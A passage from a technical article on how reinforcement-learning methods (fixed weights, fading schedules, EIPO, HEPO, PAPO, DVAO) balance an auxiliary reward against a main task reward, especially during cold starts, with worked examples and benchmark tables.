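In a cold start neither policy succeeds, so *w\** is zero and any positive weight favours the policy with more auxiliary reward. This helps if the auxiliary reward measures progress. Late in training, the two policies may succeed 95% and 94% of the time. If the less successful policy still earns 0.6 more auxiliary reward, any weight above about 0.017 favours it.

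A tiny weight, fixed throughout training, can work quite well under GRPO, because rescaling the rewards cancels the weight in groups where every attempt fails. In methods that do not rescale rewards, a tiny weight makes the early learning signal tiny. The designer also can't calculate *w\** in advance, because it depends on policies that training has not yet found.

### A fixed weight on a learned human reward

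Some recent systems still use a fixed weight. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People compared 350 pairs of clips and gave reasons for their choices, such as a shorter path or safer clearance. The researchers trained a reward model on these answers, froze it, and added its output to the task reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Some versions also learned to predict the reasons, and some had a regularisation penalty on large or abruptly changing rewards.

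| Reward model | Success, weight 0.1 | Success, weight 0.2 | Clearance, weight 0.1 | Clearance, weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 1.82 | 1.78 |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| With regularisation | 75.0% | 81.7% | 1.80 | 2.05 |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 1.99 | 2.18 |

With both models that used reasons, doubling the weight gave the robot more clearance but lowered its success rate by five points. With regularisation alone, doubling it raised the success rate. The best weight therefore seems to depend on the reward model, although most of these differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

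The robot did not face a cold start, because its task reward already gave credit for progress towards the goal and the clips came from pretrained policies or planners. The human reward mainly influenced how the robot travelled.

### Fading by time

The simplest schedule lowers the weight in a straight line from $w_0$ to zero over *T* training steps, so that $w(t) = w_0(1 - t/T)$. *PhysEDA* (2026), a system for chip-design tasks, uses a cosine curve instead:

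$$w(t) = w_{\min} + (w_0 - w_{\min})\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi t/T)}{2}$$

If the weight falls from 1 to 0, the cosine schedule is at 0.85 a quarter of the way through, while the linear schedule is at 0.75. At three quarters, they are at 0.15 and 0.25. The auxiliary reward therefore stays strong for longer at the start and fades more gently at the end. In a shorter training run on another task, the cosine schedule was no better than a small constant.

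*PhysEDA* applies its schedule to potential-based shaping, but Bahrpeyma warns that multiplying a fixed shaping term by a changing weight does not by itself preserve the best policy. If the weight falls between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure, the agent loses less shaping reward on leaving than it gained on arriving. Changing the weight only between episodes avoids this problem.

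Fading the auxiliary reward too early returns the policy to its cold start, with almost no successes to learn from, while fading it too late leaves its weight above the flipping point. *AtomicRL* (2026) describes the second problem in robot manipulation, where dense rewards sped up early learning but could later dilute the signal from finishing the task. The paper lowers the weight of these dense rewards linearly.

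Starting at full weight can also be a mistake if the auxiliary reward is learned. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) derives its reward from a graph of the states an agent has visited. On a pushing task, the agent learned more slowly with the full weight from the start than with the other schedules, apparently because the graph and the model trained on it were still unstable. The weight on a learned reward may therefore need to increase gradually before it is reduced.

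### Fading by success rate

A schedule can depend on the policy's progress instead of elapsed training time. *LaGEA* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to guide a robot, lowers the auxiliary weight as a moving average of success rises. It also adds the auxiliary reward only at steps where the task reward signals failure.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, apply the idea to language-model agents. A teacher model scores every token that the student writes by how much more probable the teacher finds it than the student does. These scores can differ even when every attempt fails, so they provide a training signal in a cold start. Their weight is

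$$\lambda_t = \max\left(1 - \frac{M_{S,t}}{M_T},\, 0\right)$$

where $M_{S,t}$ is the student's recent average score and $M_T$ is the teacher's score at the end of its own training. If the teacher scored 60 and the student now scores 15, the weight is 0.75. Once the student reaches 60, the program removes the teacher for good.

A preliminary experiment supports this rule. The experimenters trained increasingly capable versions of a 3-billion-parameter student for 15 more steps each, with and without the same teacher. The teacher helped less as the student's ability approached its own, and made results worse when the two were nearly equal.

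The main experiments covered household tasks, online shopping and simulated science experiments. The table gives average success rates over five tests.

| Training | 7B student, 1.5B teacher | 14B student, 1.5B teacher | 7B student, 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 40.9% | 40.9% | 50.8% |
| GRPO without a teacher | 53.0% | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| Teacher at a fixed weight | 39.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% |
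| Teacher faded on a preset schedule | 49.7% | 47.7% | 61.2% |
| Teacher faded by the formula above | 64.8% | 66.3% | 64.7% |

With a fixed weight, the students ended up almost exactly as good as their teachers. The preset schedule helped with the stronger teacher, but with the weaker one it did worse than training without a teacher. On the science tasks, where the weaker teacher succeeded about 13% of the time, the fixed weight reduced the 14-billion-parameter student's success rate from 25% before training to 17%. With the adaptive rule, the student reached 52%, the same as with GRPO alone, presumably because the rule stopped using the teacher almost immediately.

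These figures come from repeated tests of one final checkpoint, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The teachers had also learned these tasks with GRPO, so the tasks were not hopeless cold starts. Without any successes, GRPO could not have trained the teachers.

### A constraint that sets the weight

A constraint can adjust the auxiliary reward's weight without a schedule. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization) for agents that earn a novelty bonus as well as a game's score. EIPO trains one policy on both rewards and a reference policy on the score alone. The constraint requires the first policy to score at least as well as the reference policy.

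EIPO enforces this with a multiplier α, which can't be negative. The policy that learns from both rewards earns

$$(1+\alpha)\,r^{\text{main}} + r^{\text{aux}}$$

at each step, and the program updates the multiplier by

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \beta\,\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where β is a step size and *J* is a policy's expected return on the main reward. If the policy falls behind the reference, α rises and the main reward counts for more. Relative to the main reward, the auxiliary reward has a weight of 1/(1 + α), which is 0.67 at EIPO's starting value of α = 0.5. In the mug example, α would have to rise above 1 for training to favour policy A.

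On 61 Atari games, a run with EIPO had a 65% chance of beating one trained on the score alone, compared with 49% for a run with a fixed weight on the novelty bonus. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a run whose bonus faded linearly. In most games α rose over time, which resembles a fading schedule, but in some it fell. In Carnival, a late fall in α coincided with a jump in the score that would probably not have happened under a schedule that only fades the bonus.

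### Choosing the reference policy

The better the reference policy performs, the stricter the constraint. If the reference succeeds 80% of the time, the constraint rules out policy B in the mug example. If the reference never succeeds, policy B easily satisfies the constraint, so α does not increase.

This is a problem in hard robotics tasks, where a policy trained on the task reward alone often does badly. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) therefore trains the reference on the auxiliary reward alone. In its method, HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), the two policies each collect half of the attempts and learn from all of them. The multiplier starts at zero.

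On 29 simulated robot tasks with auxiliary rewards carefully designed by experts, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on those rewards alone. Neither EIPO nor training on a simple sum of the task and auxiliary rewards outperformed that policy. Potential-based shaping did no better than training on the task reward alone. That comparison may be unfair to shaping, because the potential was the auxiliary reward, and some of these rewards already measured changes in progress.

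HEPO also worked well with poor auxiliary rewards. Twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet, and two of them accidentally rewarded it for moving away from the cabinet. Training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44 on average, while HEPO with the same rewards scored 0.94, where 1 is the score from training on the expert-designed reward. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of runs.

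HEPO still depends on the quality of the auxiliary reward. Its results correlated at 0.9 with those of the reference policy, as one would expect if a weak reference makes the constraint too easy to satisfy. HEPO isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and it needs two policies, which takes a lot of compute for large language models.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) reverses the constraint. The policy maximises the main objective while keeping the secondary ones above chosen thresholds. This suits a language model that can already do its task and must stay harmless. In a cold start, the policy would have nothing more to learn once it had met the thresholds.

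### Giving the main advantage priority

Merging rules apply to each attempt rather than to the policy's average performance. Suppose that in a group of four answers, two correct answers and one wrong answer exceed a length limit, and the other wrong answer stays within it. If the main and auxiliary rewards are normalised separately, as in GDPO, the short wrong answer gets a main advantage of −1 and an auxiliary advantage of 1.73. Their sum, 0.73, is higher than the 0.42 that each correct answer gets.

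Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this *advantage priority inversion*. Their method, PAPO (Primary Advantage Policy Optimization), published in October 2026, prevents it with the following rule, which omits a small constant for numerical stability:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{main}} + \alpha A_{\text{aux}} & \text{if } A_{\text{main}}A_{\text{aux}} \ge 0\\[4pt] A_{\text{main}}\left[1-\tanh\left(\dfrac{\alpha|A_{\text{aux}}|}{|A_{\text{main}}|}\right)\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

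Here α is the auxiliary weight. If the two advantages have the same sign, the rule adds them. If they conflict, the auxiliary advantage can shrink the main one towards zero but can't reverse it, because the function tanh approaches 1 without reaching it. The program then normalises the results within the group. With α = 1, the example gives:

| Answer | Main | Auxiliary | Simple sum | PAPO | PAPO, normalised |
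|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long (two answers) | 1 | −0.58 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Wrong and short | −1 | 1.73 | 0.73 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Wrong and long | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.67 |

The correct answers now rank above both wrong ones, and Yuan and colleagues prove that the final normalisation always preserves this order. However, it may change the sign of an advantage. In this example, the short wrong answer ends with a positive advantage, so the update still makes it slightly more probable.

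The guarantee covers only pairs in which one attempt is above average on the main reward and the other is below. That is enough when the main reward can only be 0 or 1, but with a graded main reward, the auxiliary reward could still reverse the order of two attempts that are both above average.

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with correctness as the main reward and an 8,000-token limit as the auxiliary one. They tested the models on six sets of problems, first taking the most probable token at every step and then sampling five answers per problem.

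| Training | Accuracy, most probable | Within limit, most probable | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |

In both tests, PAPO was at least seven points more accurate than GRPO and GDPO, and about six points more accurate than the untrained model. PAPO lost its lead in keeping answers short when the models sampled their answers, which fits a method that puts correctness first. On a tool-use benchmark, its gain over GRPO was smaller (89.9% versus 87.7%), and both averaged the same number of tool calls.

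### Weights that follow the variance

DVAO (Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization), which Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, introduced in May 2026, recalculates the weights for every group:

$$A=\sum_k \tilde w_k A_k,\qquad \tilde w_k=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

Here $w_k$ is the designer's nominal weight for reward *k*, $\sigma_k$ is that reward's standard deviation within the group and $A_k$ is its normalised advantage. A reward that varies more gets a larger weight. If the nominal weights are equal and the auxiliary reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, the main reward's weight is 0.33 when one answer in 16 is correct and rises to 0.5 when half of the answers are correct.

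DVAO ranks the answers in the same order as GRPO's weighted total, even though its weighting looks like an automatic schedule. Multiplying $A_k$ by $\sigma_k$ gives back the raw reward minus its mean, so DVAO's advantage is GRPO's weighted total with a different divisor. In the example with four answers and equal weights, the short wrong answer gets the same advantage as the correct ones, 0.27, so DVAO does not put the main goal first.

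It does change the size of each group's update. For two rewards with equal weighted spreads and a correlation of ρ, the update is √((1 + ρ)/2) times as large as GRPO's. This factor is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.5 for a correlation of −0.5, so groups in which the rewards conflict produce smaller updates.

The next table gives accuracy, followed by the share of answers that met the length limit (in mathematics) or had the right format (in tool use).

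| Training | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | Tool use, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% / 90.4% | 33.3% / 94.3% | 47.8% / 0% |
| GRPO, accuracy reward only | 39.9% / 77.8% | 52.6% / 63.5% | 52.3% / 0% |
| GRPO, weighted sum | 39.0% / 96.4% | 46.3% / 98.7% | 58.4% / 76.4% |
| GDPO | 13.4% / 97.8% | 14.7% / 100% | 60.1% / 68.1% |
| DVAO | 42.2% / 99.9% | 47.5% / 99.9% | 63.0% / 79.2% |

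DVAO beat the weighted sum in every column, though by only one to five points of accuracy. With the larger mathematics model, DVAO was five points less accurate than training on correctness alone, so the length reward still interfered with the main goal. GDPO's mathematics scores were lower than those of the untrained models. GDPO did not do this badly in other comparisons, which suggests that something went wrong in these runs.

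Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO may give too much weight to an auxiliary reward whose variation is mostly noise. The rescaled output of an untrained reward model would be an example.

### While every attempt fails

In a cold start the main reward is always zero, and none of these methods then lets it restrain the auxiliary reward.

| Method | What happens while every attempt fails |
|---|---|
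| Fading by time | The auxiliary weight falls even if the policy has learned nothing |
| Fading by success rate | The auxiliary reward keeps its full weight |
| EIPO and HEPO | Both policies score zero, so the multiplier has no reason to change |
| PAPO | The main advantage is zero, so the rule passes on the auxiliary advantage |
| DVAO | The main reward has no variance, so the auxiliary reward gets a weight of 1 |

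This is useful if the auxiliary reward measures progress. It is also an advantage over *gating*, a common rule that gives the auxiliary reward only to attempts that succeed at the main goal. Gating protects the main goal but leaves the policy with nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

These methods offer little protection when the auxiliary reward doesn't lead to success. In Wang's household experiments, rewarding predictable observations drove success almost to zero. A policy stuck in that state would never trigger a correction based on success, so a method that fades the reward as success rises would keep the harmful reward at full strength indefinitely.

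Fading the auxiliary reward over time would eventually remove it, but under GRPO it would keep nearly its full effect until close to the end of the schedule, because normalisation cancels its weight in groups where every response fails. PAPO's final normalisation cancels its auxiliary weight in the same way. Huang and colleagues avoid this by adding the teacher's term to the loss separately, outside the group normalisation. A designer could do the same with any auxiliary reward by normalising it first and then multiplying its advantage by the fading weight. A fade that depends on success also needs a deadline, after which the designer replaces the auxiliary reward if the policy has still not succeeded.
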